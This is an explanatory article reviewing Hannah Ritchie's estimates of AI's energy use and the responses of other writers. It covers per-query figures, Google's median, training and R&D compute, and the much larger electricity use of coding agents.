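# Responses to Hannah Ritchie's account of AI's environmental impact

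## What did Hannah Ritchie say about AI's energy use?

Hannah Ritchie is a data researcher and the Deputy Editor and Science Outreach Lead of Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes research and charts on large global problems. Since November 2024, she has argued there and in her newsletter that asking a chatbot questions adds very little to a person's energy use, but that AI's total electricity demand is a real problem, especially for local grids.

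Most of her calculations use watt-hours (Wh). Watts measure how fast a device uses energy, so multiplying watts by hours gives the energy used. For example, a 100-watt bulb uses 200 Wh in two hours. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the usual unit on electricity bills, and a trillion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), which is used for countries and industries.

AI uses electricity both for training, the computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a request. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that training a model like GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, took 20 to 25 megawatts (million watts) for about three months. That energy has already been used, whether or not anyone asks the model another question. Each new question requires a little more energy for inference,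 and this extra amount, the marginal energy, is mostly what Ritchie means when she gives the energy use of a query.

### From total demand to one question

Ritchie's first article on the subject, *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, came out in November 2024 and covered AI's total energy use. She had put off writing it because the data were poor, and she complained that journalists quoted large-sounding figures without saying how much energy everything else uses. The International Energy Agency (IEA) had estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh in 2022, just under 2% of the world's electricity. AI's part of this appeared small, as the researcher Alex de Vries had calculated that the servers delivered in 2023 by Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, would use 5 to 10 TWh a year at full capacity.

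She also cited a precedent from 2010 to 2018, when the computing done in data centres grew by more than 550% while their energy use grew by 6%. But the load was very uneven. Data centres used about 17% of Ireland's electricity, and she said she did not want to call AI's demand a "nothingburger".

Many readers asked Ritchie what to think about their own use of ChatGPT, and she answered in May 2025 with *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*. She admitted that she had felt a bit guilty herself, because of a common rule of thumb that a ChatGPT question takes ten times as much energy as a Google search. But she replied that a Google search uses so little energy that ten times as much is still very little. She took her figure of 3 Wh per question from the writer Andy Masley, whose assumptions she had checked.

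The UK generates about 4,500 kWh of electricity per person per year, or roughly 12,000 Wh a day. Ten questions a day at 3 Wh each use 30 Wh, which is 0.25% of that daily figure. Ritchie gave it as 0.2%. She thought few people would ask a hundred questions a day, which would use 300 Wh, and she put that at around 2%. Americans use about three times as much electricity as Britons, so for them she gave 0.09% and 0.9%.

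Ritchie explained in a footnote that the 12,000 Wh covers the whole economy, including public transport, services and industry as well as households. The same 30 Wh would be a larger percentage of home use alone. There is a reasonable case for her choice, since the electricity behind a ChatGPT answer is used in a data centre rather than the user's home. Still, readers could easily mistake 0.2% for a share of their household bill. At home, 30 Wh would run a 60-watt television for half an hour.

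Ritchie also compared the carbon emissions from asking AI ten questions a day with the average person's footprint. She used estimates of 2 to 3 grams of CO2 per question, including a share of the emissions from training, and took the higher figure, which comes to about 11 kg a year. The average Briton's annual footprint from energy and industry, counting imported goods, is about 7 tonnes, so the questions add 0.16%. For an American they add 0.07%. Ritchie also reproduced a chart of Masley's in which giving up 50,000 questions, nearly fourteen years' worth at ten a day, saved less CO2 than recycling or changing light bulbs. She noted that changes to diet, cars, home heating and flights can often save tonnes in a single year.

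Ritchie already suspected that 3 Wh per question was too high, and she repeated the electricity calculation with Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh. At that rate, ten questions a day use 3 Wh, which is 0.025% of 12,000 Wh, though she gave it as 0.02%. A person would have to ask a hundred questions to use the 30 Wh that ten used under the earlier estimate. She would not vouch for exactly 0.3 Wh, but she bet that the true figure was closer to it than to 3 Wh. She found it absurd that outsiders were left arguing over a tenfold difference when the companies knew the answer.

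In the same article, Ritchie limited her claim to people who type questions to a chatbot, even fairly often. It does not cover people who generate a lot of high-quality video or audio, for which she had no figures but expected a much larger footprint. She called AI's total energy demand a problem, but said individuals' questions make up a relatively small part of it.

### Where 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh come from

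Both numbers are estimates by outsiders, who based them on the computation behind an answer and the power the chips draw. Epoch AI traced the 3 Wh to a 2023 paper by de Vries, who started from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That estimate assumed a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) running on Nvidia's A100 chips. It also assumed that a typical user feeds in 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words) and gets back 2,000 (about 1,500 words). De Vries then assumed that the servers drew their maximum power.

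Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o. Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, and Epoch AI assumed 100 billion of those and an answer of 500 tokens:

500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

Nvidia's newer H100 chip can do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would need a tenth of a second of one chip's time. Chips that serve chatbots run far below full speed. Epoch AI assumed 10%, which stretches the time to one second. Each chip, with its share of the server and the building's overheads, draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average perhaps 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

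1,050 watts × 1 second ÷ 3,600 = about 0.3 Wh

Epoch AI thought that most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the length of the answer. The better chip and the smaller number of active parameters account for much of the rest. Epoch AI chose assumptions that leaned towards high energy use at each step, and thought that other plausible ones could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

### Why the estimate fell and the conclusion did not

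Epoch AI published this on 7 February 2025, three months before Ritchie's ChatGPT article, so she had the lower number in May and chose to lead with the higher one to be on the safe side. By August she had more reason to trust the lower one. In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but Ritchie gave this little weight because he showed no working. On 21 August Google published its own account, which Vahdat and Dean (2025) introduced in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*. Google put the median energy use of a text query to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 Wh.

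Ritchie responded the same day with an update, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025). She rounded Google's figure up to 0.3 Wh to match Epoch AI's, and now gave ten questions a day as 0.03% of a Briton's electricity. (The exact answer is still about 0.025%; she had rounded it down in May.)

Ritchie attributed the fall in her estimate to greater efficiency. Google reported that its median query had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh, though Ritchie wrote 9. She inferred that 3 Wh had been a fair estimate for 2024 but was now out of date. Epoch AI gave a somewhat different explanation, that 3 Wh was too high mainly because few people ever wanted 1,500-word answers. The two explanations may both be right, since Google and OpenAI run different systems. But nobody had measured ChatGPT becoming ten times more efficient between May and August, and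 Ritchie's estimate fell tenfold in those months because better evidence led her to put a different number first.

The carbon figure fell even further, from 2 or 3 grams a question to 0.03 grams. At ten questions a day, that is about 110 grams a year instead of 11 kg. Ritchie was surprised by how low the new figure was. She noted that Google had left out training and counted its purchases of clean power, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

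Her conclusion did not depend on the lower estimates. Ten questions a day came to only 0.25% of a Briton's electricity use at 3 Wh each, even before the tenfold cut. If a question used 30 Wh, ten times her original assumption, the share would be 2.5%. She did not treat 0.24 Wh as definitive, and kept a working range of 0.3 to 3 Wh for a typical query. She also kept the exception for video. She doubted the only estimate she had found, nearly 1 kWh for a five-second clip, but had no better one.

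### The household comparison tool

In February 2026 Ritchie released an interactive tool for comparing the energy use of everyday activities, and introduced it in a post called *Does that use a lot of energy?*. She wanted to give people a sense of which uses are big and which are small, and asked readers not to quarrel over whether their bulb draws 10 watts or 8.5. In the tool's methodology notes she lists a median ChatGPT query at 0.3 Wh, a full kettle at about 100 Wh, a ten-minute electric shower at 1,583 Wh and a mile in a petrol car at about 1,000 Wh. By those figures, a full kettle uses as much energy as more than 300 queries, and the shower as much as more than 5,000.

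Chris Preist of the University of Bristol corrected one of Ritchie's comparisons in a comment on her post. She had first listed an hour of Netflix or YouTube at 18 to 20 Wh, not counting the screen. Preist pointed out that this was attributed energy, which gives each viewer a share of the power that network equipment uses. That equipment runs all the time and draws hardly any more when somebody starts a film. Her ChatGPT figure was marginal and included no share of the energy used in training, so the two figures should not have been on the same chart.

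Ritchie accepted the point and within days cut her estimate of the energy used by an hour of streaming to about 0.2 Wh. This reduced the equivalent of an hour of Netflix from at least 60 ChatGPT questions to less than one.

### The articles of 2026

In her next article, *How much electricity does AI consume?* [2025 summary], Ritchie used new IEA figures to estimate that AI used around 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and data centres of all kinds 1.5%. The year in the title is the year of the data. A copy that Leury (2026) forwarded to a discussion group shows that she sent the article to subscribers on 5 May 2026.

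Ritchie kept her estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a single text question, and found support for it in a set of benchmarks called AI Energy Score. These measure only the chips' energy use, so she allowed for up to double to cover cooling and everything else in the building, which gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6 Wh depending on length. A hundred questions use about 30 Wh, which the average American uses in just over a minute. She added one new exception for heavy users of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps), whose footprint she called "not so negligible".

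A year before the article, Ritchie had said without giving numbers that chatbot questions are a small part of AI's electricity use. In the article, she also estimated their share. She assumed, following the IEA, that people ask 10 billion questions a day, about four times what OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, and that each uses 1 Wh, a generous estimate. The questions would then use 3.65 TWh a year, only about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

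Ritchie could not say what used the other 98%. She thought the most likely explanation was AI that people use without asking for it, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, with some also going to training, video and business software. The 98% is a rough estimate of what remains, because companies do not publish how they divide their computing power. But the assumptions behind it would have to be wrong by a large factor for simple text questions to be the main use.

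On 20 July 2026 Ritchie combined the two halves of her argument in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* She judged that inference probably uses far more electricity than training. Her evidence was thin because companies rarely publish training figures, but Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a fairly large model, used 0.31 TWh, or about 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. She also tested her conclusion on longer questions. The European Union uses about 17,000 Wh of electricity per person per day across its whole economy, enough for 6,800 questions with 7,500 words of input each.

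Ritchie gave more weight than before to where the electricity comes from. She wrote that how companies generate power arguably matters more for the climate than how much they use, since answering a question on a coal-heavy grid causes far more emissions than answering it on one rich in renewables or nuclear. This qualifies her May 2025 calculation, which used 3 grams of emissions per question wherever the data centre was. Globally, she saw geography as the main difficulty, because a small number of grids serve everyone's demand for AI.

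Ritchie first complained about company secrecy in November 2024. In December 2026, she and two colleagues, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler, proposed in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI companies be required to report publicly how much computing power they use.

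## Who accepted her argument, and why?

Andy Masley made the argument before Ritchie did. He writes a newsletter, has a physics degree and taught physics for seven years, but says he is not an authority on AI and energy. He had published a long post, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, by 23 January 2025, when the screenwriter John August recommended it, more than three months before Ritchie's ChatGPT article. By the end of April, Masley had condensed the post into a cheat sheet of the same name.

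### Masley's argument

Masley wrote the long post after people at parties kept telling him that using ChatGPT was terrible for the planet. He thought they were overestimating the effect, and that this mistake was harmful because the climate movement has limited time and people. He credited the movement with shifting its focus from telling individuals to switch off lights towards funding clean energy and building better grids. Masley argued that activists should help people switch to green heating before they ask anyone to hang laundry out to dry. Using a chatbot has a smaller effect than drying laundry, so by this reasoning it is also too small to campaign about.

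Much of the rest of Masley's argument is about proportion. He answered the comparison between chatbots and Google searches by pointing out that a digital clock draws a million times as much power as an analogue watch, yet nobody worries about digital clocks. Ritchie later gave much the same answer. Masley also wanted people to weigh emissions against usefulness. He argued that a children's hospital emits more than a cruise ship, but closing the hospital first would be a bad idea. He accepted that chatbots' emissions would not be worth it if chatbots were no use at all.

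Critics said that ChatGPT used as much energy as 20,000 American households. Masley replied that it was answering a billion messages a day, or 50,000 for each of those households, and he thought that was a good use of the energy.

Masley answered the common objection that small amounts add up by saying that the total grows but the share does not. If chatbots cause a 100,000th of each person's emissions, they cause about a 100,000th of everyone's combined. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the questions people choose to ask. Masley said his posts did not cover the climate impact of AI beyond chatbots, and in the long post he made an exception for AI video, which he would avoid.

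His evidence that the worry distracts people is weaker than his evidence that the energy use is small. He described the parties and the shaming he had seen online. *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad for the environment* added that some large organisations had refused to buy chatbot access because of the environmental impact of prompts. This suggests that people worry about chatbots, but not that they would otherwise have worked for cleaner grids. Ritchie had no data on this either. She wrote that her "sense" was that many climate-conscious people felt guilty about using ChatGPT and judged others for it.

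Some critics accused Masley himself of distracting people from AI's other effects on the environment by focusing on single prompts. He replied in *Mapping the AI and environment debate* on 30 August 2025 that he had hoped people would think less about their own lifestyles and more about changing the energy system, and that he didn't think one post could cover every environmental question about AI.

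### What Ritchie took from him

Ritchie usually does her own calculations from scratch. This time she had come across Masley's posts, checked their assumptions and found that he used many of the same rules of thumb she would have used, so she decided not to repeat the work. She gave a summary and sent readers to his cheat sheet for the details. At least one of them kept reading his newsletter and later commented there that they had discovered it through her link.

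Her May 2025 article is therefore a check of Masley's reasoning, not a second measurement. The check is useful because she works with this kind of data and could have spotted a bad comparison. But citing both of them does not double the evidence for 3 Wh, because both relied on the rule of thumb about Google searches, which Ritchie had already quoted in 2024. In *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment*, Masley wrote that it was hard to find who had first suggested 3 Wh, and that some people traced it to an offhand comment by a technology executive. By the estimates Ritchie later preferred, the figure was about ten times too high for 2025, so the error weakened their own case.

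The chart Ritchie reused is rougher than it looks. August had described it in January, so it goes back to Masley's first post. The original came from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, and Masley added the bar for 50,000 questions. He multiplied 3 Wh per question by the American electricity average of about 0.37 grams of CO2 per Wh, which gives roughly 55 kg. Ritchie's own figure of 3 grams per question would give 150 kg, and she did not mention the difference. The chart still supports her main point, because even 150 kg covers nearly fourteen years of questions, while each of the other bars covers one year of a lifestyle change.

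Masley has since distanced himself from his early graphs. In *A pause (for now) on AI and the environment posts*, he offered $50 to anyone who found an error that invalidated one of his core arguments. The offer did not cover the graphs in his first post, because he had based them on "rough back of the envelope math".

### How certain each of them was

Masley writes in the current cheat sheet that the numbers are "completely clear and final" and that anyone who disagrees is "deeply mistaken". Ritchie would not vouch for any exact figure, but she may never have seen this wording, because the current cheat sheet assumes 0.3 Wh and is therefore later than the version she checked. The technology newsletter TidBITS quoted an earlier version in *Why Using ChatGPT Is Not Bad for the Environment*. In that version, Masley already answered the question of whether people should boycott ChatGPT with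 a "resounding and conclusive" no, but the quoted passage does not include the sentence about clear and final numbers.

They disagree less than this suggests, because Masley is certain of the conclusion and not of each number. In the long post, he warned readers to assume "significant error bars in either direction" and to look at the proportions. He also had a reason to think that no realistic error would change the answer. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, written in response to an investigation of May 2025, he calculated an upper limit from the number of chips. He supposed that Microsoft and OpenAI had the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, that each drew 700 watts all day, and that they did nothing except answer a billion ChatGPT prompts:

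800,000 × 700 watts × 24 hours ÷ 1 billion prompts = 13.4 Wh per prompt

The 700 watts in this calculation covers only the chip, so the result isn't quite the maximum he took it for. Epoch AI allows 1,500 watts to include the rest of the server and the building, which gives about 29 Wh per prompt. That is nearly ten times Ritchie's original figure, but ten prompts a day would still be a small share of a Briton's electricity use. The numbers of chips and prompts are also estimates, but this calculation supports Masley's confidence better than Ritchie's agreement with him does, because it doesn't start from the 3 Wh rule of thumb.

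Ritchie and Masley differ more on AI as a whole. Ritchie called its total energy demand a problem. In August 2025, Masley was "pretty uncertain" about AI's overall effect on the environment but suspected it would be good. His reason was that AI could help cut more emissions elsewhere than data centres cause. He told readers they could accept his view of personal prompts without accepting his view of AI's overall effect.

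By July 2026, Masley was giving a wider range for prompts. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (2026), he told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, that it would take something like 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions and water use by 1%. The cheat sheet puts the number at about 1,000. He said he deferred to independent experts who are more critical of AI than he is, and named EcoLogits, an organisation that estimates the energy and water use of AI models. An average American emits about 45 kg of CO2 a day, so if 200 prompts add 1%, each causes about 2 grams. That is close to the 2 to 3 grams that Ritchie used in May 2025 and dropped in August. But ten such prompts a day would add only 0.05%. Masley said he knew of no major researcher who found individual chatbot use worth worrying about.

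Masley's comparison with streaming has held up less well. In the long post, he equated an hour of Netflix with 100 questions. In the interview, he guessed that one prompt matched ten to twenty minutes of Netflix, which makes an hour equal to three to six prompts. Ritchie had made an even larger correction to her own streaming figure that February, after Preist's comment. Kettles and showers are safer comparisons because they don't require dividing a shared network's energy among its users.

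### What other writers took from her

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, had already praised Masley's cheat sheet in April 2025 as by far the most convincing rebuttal he had seen. On 6 May he linked to Ritchie's article and wrote that she had "a lot more credibility in this area than Andy or myself", citing her positions at Our World in Data and the University of Oxford. He also wrote that she "explores some of the numbers herself", which is fair for the British and American percentages, but readers could easily think she had also confirmed the 3 Wh figure.

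Willison expected people to object that users' combined demand drives companies to build data centres, and he quoted Ritchie's statement that total demand is a problem. He also shared Arthur Clune's calculation for much heavier use, which found that a developer using $100 worth of tokens a day could have the same environmental impact over a year as a short-haul flight.

Willison kept his reservations about the industry. In June 2025 he called the gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's company, the biggest environmental scandal in AI at the time. On 29 November he calculated that a ChatGPT question used as much energy as about five seconds of Netflix, using an older and much higher estimate for streaming than Ritchie's corrected one. But he added that training, data centre construction and the competition between companies "all add up to a very significant carbon footprint"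 for the industry. In February 2026 he was still complaining that the major AI companies would not fully quantify their energy use.

Many programmers had moved from asking chatbots questions to using coding agents, so they had reason to ask whether Ritchie's conclusion applied to those too. Trey Hunner, who teaches the programming language Python, addressed this in February 2026 in *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code* (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots). He wrote that he leaned heavily on Ritchie's analysis because he found her way of framing the data helpful, but he called her estimates "inherently fuzzy" because AI companies publish so little.

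Hunner also saw that Ritchie's "median query" did not describe an agent working through a large body of code. Using another programmer's estimate of his own heavy use, he put a day of it at about 1.6% of an average American's carbon footprint, which he called "not nothing". He wanted a carbon tax, which would remove the need to argue about each activity separately. Without one, he thought a shared sense of which problems are large was useful because it affects what gets attention, research and regulation. That is a more modest reason than Masley's for making the comparisons, and it doesn't depend on showing that worry about chatbots takes effort away from other climate work.

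Hunner was more concerned about data centres' effects on local grids. He compared the centres to the pig farms of eastern North Carolina, which are a small part of a global problem but a serious problem for people who live nearby.

The AI publication Transformer used a different part of Ritchie's work. Its article *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* cites her analysis of an IEA forecast, in which AI data centres add 223 TWh to the world's annual electricity demand by 2030, air conditioning adds 697 TWh and electric vehicles add 854 TWh. This supports her claim about AI's share of global growth in demand, but doesn't show how much energy a question uses. For that, Transformer relied on figures from AI companies, and it slightly understated the result. It said 1,000 questions a day would use "significantly less than 1%" of an American household's electricity,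 but at the 0.2 to 0.3 Wh per question it cited, they would use 0.7% to 1%.

Transformer pointed out that the IEA's scenarios do not include anything like artificial general intelligence, and that Epoch AI's forecasts for data centres in 2030 are 50% to 100% higher. Even on Epoch's forecasts, AI's growth would only be about the same as that of air conditioning or electric vehicles. Transformer also noted that figures for single questions often leave out training, and expressed concern that American officials and executives were planning to power AI with fossil fuels.

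Sam Gilbert reached much the same view four days after Ritchie's article, though he names neither her nor Masley in his text. In *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Gilbert (2025) used a figure of 2.9 Wh per question from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation. An electric oven uses 4 kWh in an hour, so he calculated that roasting a tray of potatoes takes as much electricity as 1,379 questions. He saw little environmental reason to discourage people from using ChatGPT, and thought they would do better to insulate their homes.

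Gilbert comes closest of these writers to being an independent supporter, but he did not measure anything either. His figure of 2.9 Wh is close enough to the usual 3 Wh that it could well have the same origin, and he also cited Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, as Ritchie had. He added an estimate that individuals' use of language models might be as little as 3% of all AI use. A year later, Ritchie estimated that chatbot questions used about 2% of the electricity in AI-focused data centres. These similar figures do not confirm each other, because the first is a share of AI use and the second is a share of electricity.

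Gilbert was more worried about training and about where companies put their data centres. He thought competition led developers to waste electricity in training, although they could demonstrably cut their use by two-thirds. He also described how demand from new data centres in west London led the Greater London Authority to warn housebuilders in 2022 that they would get no grid connections in three boroughs for 13 years. He suggested that governments may need to make AI companies report how much electricity and water they use and where their power comes from. This was more than a year before Ritchie and her colleagues proposed compulsory reporting of computing power.

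## Are the figures for a single query reliable and complete?

Ritchie's supporters mostly relied on the same few estimates as she did. Other writers have looked at what companies leave out of their data, what training adds, how much more energy AI agents use, and whether Ritchie compared like with like.

### Google's median

The best evidence for a low figure comes from Google, which measured its own machines. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the median text question to Gemini at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the servers' other processors and memory 0.06 Wh, spare machines waiting for a surge in traffic 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. When the researchers counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh, so Google could have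 published a lower number. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device.

The main objection is to the use of a median, the middle value in a ranked list, which stays the same however large the top values become. Suppose five questions use 0.1, 0.2, 0.24, 0.3 and 0.4 Wh. If the last one came with a 75,000-word document, it would use about 40 Wh by Epoch AI's estimate, but the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

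| | Five short questions | Four short questions and one very long one |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Mean | 0.25 Wh | 8.2 Wh |
| Total | 1.24 Wh | 40.84 Wh |

Very long questions are surely much rarer than one in five, but Google's real data are skewed too. According to Elsworth and colleagues, a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, because they are very long or go to models that few people use. The researchers chose the median because these prompts would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. That is a fair reason, but multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total.

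Google's researchers calculated the average energy per question for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle question. The result isn't quite the energy used by the middle question itself. Ritchie described it as the figure for a response of median length and depth, but Google didn't calculate that.

Ritchie wrote on 21 August 2025, the day Google published its figures, that she could not tell how long a median answer was without the distribution. She had also asked Google about Deep Research, a mode that produces long reports, but Google had no separate figure for it. Later that week, the climate writer Ketan Joshi criticised the omission more harshly in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, and named Ritchie's update as an example of the story Google wanted told. He thought Google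 could easily have published the mean and the range, but had chosen not to because the total would look much worse. He also objected that Google had covered only text while encouraging people to generate video.

Joshi is right that the total can't be worked out from the median. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) used a model to estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models, with half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Queries 15 times longer than usual had a median of 3.91 Wh. They calculated that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 GWh, a mean of 0.7 Wh per query, more than twice the median. If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh and the mean to 1.7 Wh.

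This does little to undermine Ritchie's estimate of the total. In May 2026 she calculated that chatbot questions use about 2% of the electricity in AI-focused data centres, assuming 1 Wh per question rather than the median. At 1.7 Wh, the share would be 4%. The median is a reasonable guide for individuals who ask ordinary questions. In July 2026 Ritchie pointed out in Our World in Data that most queries are simple, so the median one is probably small.

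Other estimates of the energy a large commercial chatbot uses for a short answer are close to Google's. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. The 33 for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100, but they cover very different models, and some count only the energy used by the chips. The five that describe the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a similar large commercial system, are all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

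One of the five figures is Sam Altman's 0.34 Wh. In August 2025, Ritchie questioned whether OpenAI had calculated it independently or Altman had wanted a number to publish and found Epoch AI's. Three of the others are estimates modelled by outsiders, which leaves Google's as the only measurement. Ritchie called Google's report "extremely welcome" because it described a method that critics could at least challenge, unlike Altman's single sentence.

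The evidence on video is still poor. Bahi gives 124 Wh for a short clip, about as much energy as 360 short answers, but the estimates behind that figure range from 4 to 944 Wh and all come from open models. The highest is the figure of nearly 1 kWh that Ritchie doubted. She thought it described OpenAI's Sora, but Bahi lists it under CogVideoX. Her exception for people who make a lot of video therefore still stands, but there is no reliable figure for how much energy those videos use.

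### Training and research

Ritchie noted in August 2025 that Google's figure excludes training. In July 2026 she cited the small share of AI's electricity used to train Grok 4 as a sign that inference uses far more than training.

One training run is not enough to settle this. Many companies train models, and each may release several a year. Before the final run that produces a finished model, a company also runs experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% of such spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

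If OpenAI's ratio also applied to Grok 4, developing the model would have used about 3.2 TWh of electricity instead of 0.31 TWh, or 2% of the year's total for AI-focused data centres instead of 0.2%. This is only a rough illustration, because Grok's developer may divide its computing differently. Denain and Wu also warn that chips tend to be less busy during research than during a final training run, so spending is an imperfect measure of computation.

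Some company-wide figures are evidence against Ritchie's conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. At MiniMax the split was $142 million to $38 million over nine months, and at Z.ai it was $183 million to $9 million over six. The two Chinese companies' figures come from their stock-market filings. Anthropic's are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections. If electricity use roughly follows spending, all three companies used more electricity for research and development than for serving users.

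But Ritchie's claim was about AI as a whole, and companies like these run only part of it. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, and doubted that their leading AI laboratories used even half of that. The rest goes to cloud customers and other internal uses. If Ritchie is right that AI in search, advertising and social media feeds uses much of the electricity, inference could still be the larger use overall. That argument is better than the one from Grok 4, but it depends on a breakdown that companies don't publish.

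The effect of counting development is easier to estimate for a single question. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. This is twice Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, which covered only inference. An average American household would need to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. For a Briton, ten a day would come to 0.05% of Ritchie's figure for daily electricity use, 12,000 Wh. Counting development may double the figure for a question, but it hardly affects her conclusion about people who use chatbots.

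### Agents

AI agents affect electricity use much more than single chatbot questions do. In August 2025, Ritchie made an exception for anyone who was "an extreme power user", and the programmer Simon Couch thought he probably was one. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) accepted her conclusion for people who type questions into a chatbot. But he spends much of his working day running two or three copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and he could learn little about his own electricity use from the figure for a median question.

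An agent uses more energy because it processes the earlier conversation again at each step. When Couch types an instruction, the model might request a file, which his computer sends back along with the whole conversation so far. The model might then request something else, so one message can set off five or ten long queries. Instructions and tool descriptions fill almost 20,000 tokens before he types anything.

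Couch could see from his logs how many tokens he had used, but he had to guess how much energy each one took. He started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a question with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token that the model writes as for one that it reads, so he assumed that writing also takes five times the energy:

40 Wh ÷ (100,000 + 5 × 530) = about 390 Wh per million tokens read

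That makes 1,950 Wh per million tokens written. Most of what an agent reads is cached text it has already processed, and Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal price for reading text to re-read it. Couch therefore used 39 Wh per million cached tokens. His median session used 41 Wh and his median day 1,300 Wh, about as much as an extra dishwasher load. He called the assumption that energy follows price "pretty silly", since prices also reflect business strategy.

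Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, published a longer record in August 2026 in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. Hausfather applied three published sets of energy figures, including Couch's, and estimated that he had used about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330, or roughly 150 Wh per prompt. At the usual rate for chatbot questions, the same number of prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

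Hausfather's average of 3 kWh a day is large even compared with Ritchie's per-person totals for electricity use across the whole economy. It is a quarter of her 12 kWh for a Briton, 18% of her 17 kWh for a European Union resident, and about 9% of an American's share. The top of his range, 5.9 kWh, is about half of the British total. The carbon share is smaller because electricity causes only part of a person's emissions. Hausfather estimated that a year of his use emits 370 kg of CO2 equivalent (all greenhouse gases, expressed as CO2), about 2% of an average American's emissions.

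Ritchie had reached a similar result three months before him. Hausfather compared his 3 kWh with a heavy user of hers who needs 2.4 kWh a day, and the original is in Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, from May 2026. She imagined someone who gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours. The IEA's estimate for a complex agent task was 50 Wh for the chips alone, and she doubled it to cover the rest of the data centre:

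4 tasks × 6 hours × 100 Wh = 2,400 Wh

She put this at around 7% of an average American's electricity use and said "it's not nothing either". She gave no percentage for Britain, but by her figures it would be 20%.

Her July 2026 article in Our World in Data is less clear on this point. It gives 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an agent and 50 Wh for one that involves reasoning, and describes both as relatively small compared with a person's daily electricity use. Both figures again cover only the chips, and this time Ritchie did not double them. Her description is fair for one request, but the article does not mention the heavy user she imagined in May, who would use 14% of a European's total daily electricity.

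The token counts in the two logs are reliable, but the energy figures are much less so. The estimates are close, at about 69 Wh per million tokens for Couch's median session and 53 Wh for Hausfather's eight weeks, but both assume that re-reading cached text takes about a tenth of the energy of reading new text, because Anthropic prices it that way. No company has published the real ratio. Hausfather tested values from 1% to 25%, and Bahi attributes most of the spread in the estimates to this unknown and calls the agent figures the least certain in the collection.

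Other evidence suggests that the two men's agents work in a typical way. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested eight leading models on programming tasks and found that agents used far more tokens than a chat about code, mainly because they read much more. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, where the median agent request contained 68,000 tokens, about 93% of them cached, compared with around 1,000 for the median chat question.

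Couch and Hausfather use their agents unusually heavily. Couch's median session used 41 Wh and Hausfather's used about 600 Wh, mostly because Hausfather's sessions were far longer. Hausfather places himself well above the typical user, and Ostrovsky reports that more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. But a single agent task can change the result for a lighter user too. In one of Bahi's examples, a person spends a day's AI use on 20 short questions, three reasoning questions, one question about a long document, two generated images and one agent task. The agent task accounts for 85% of the day's 176 Wh.

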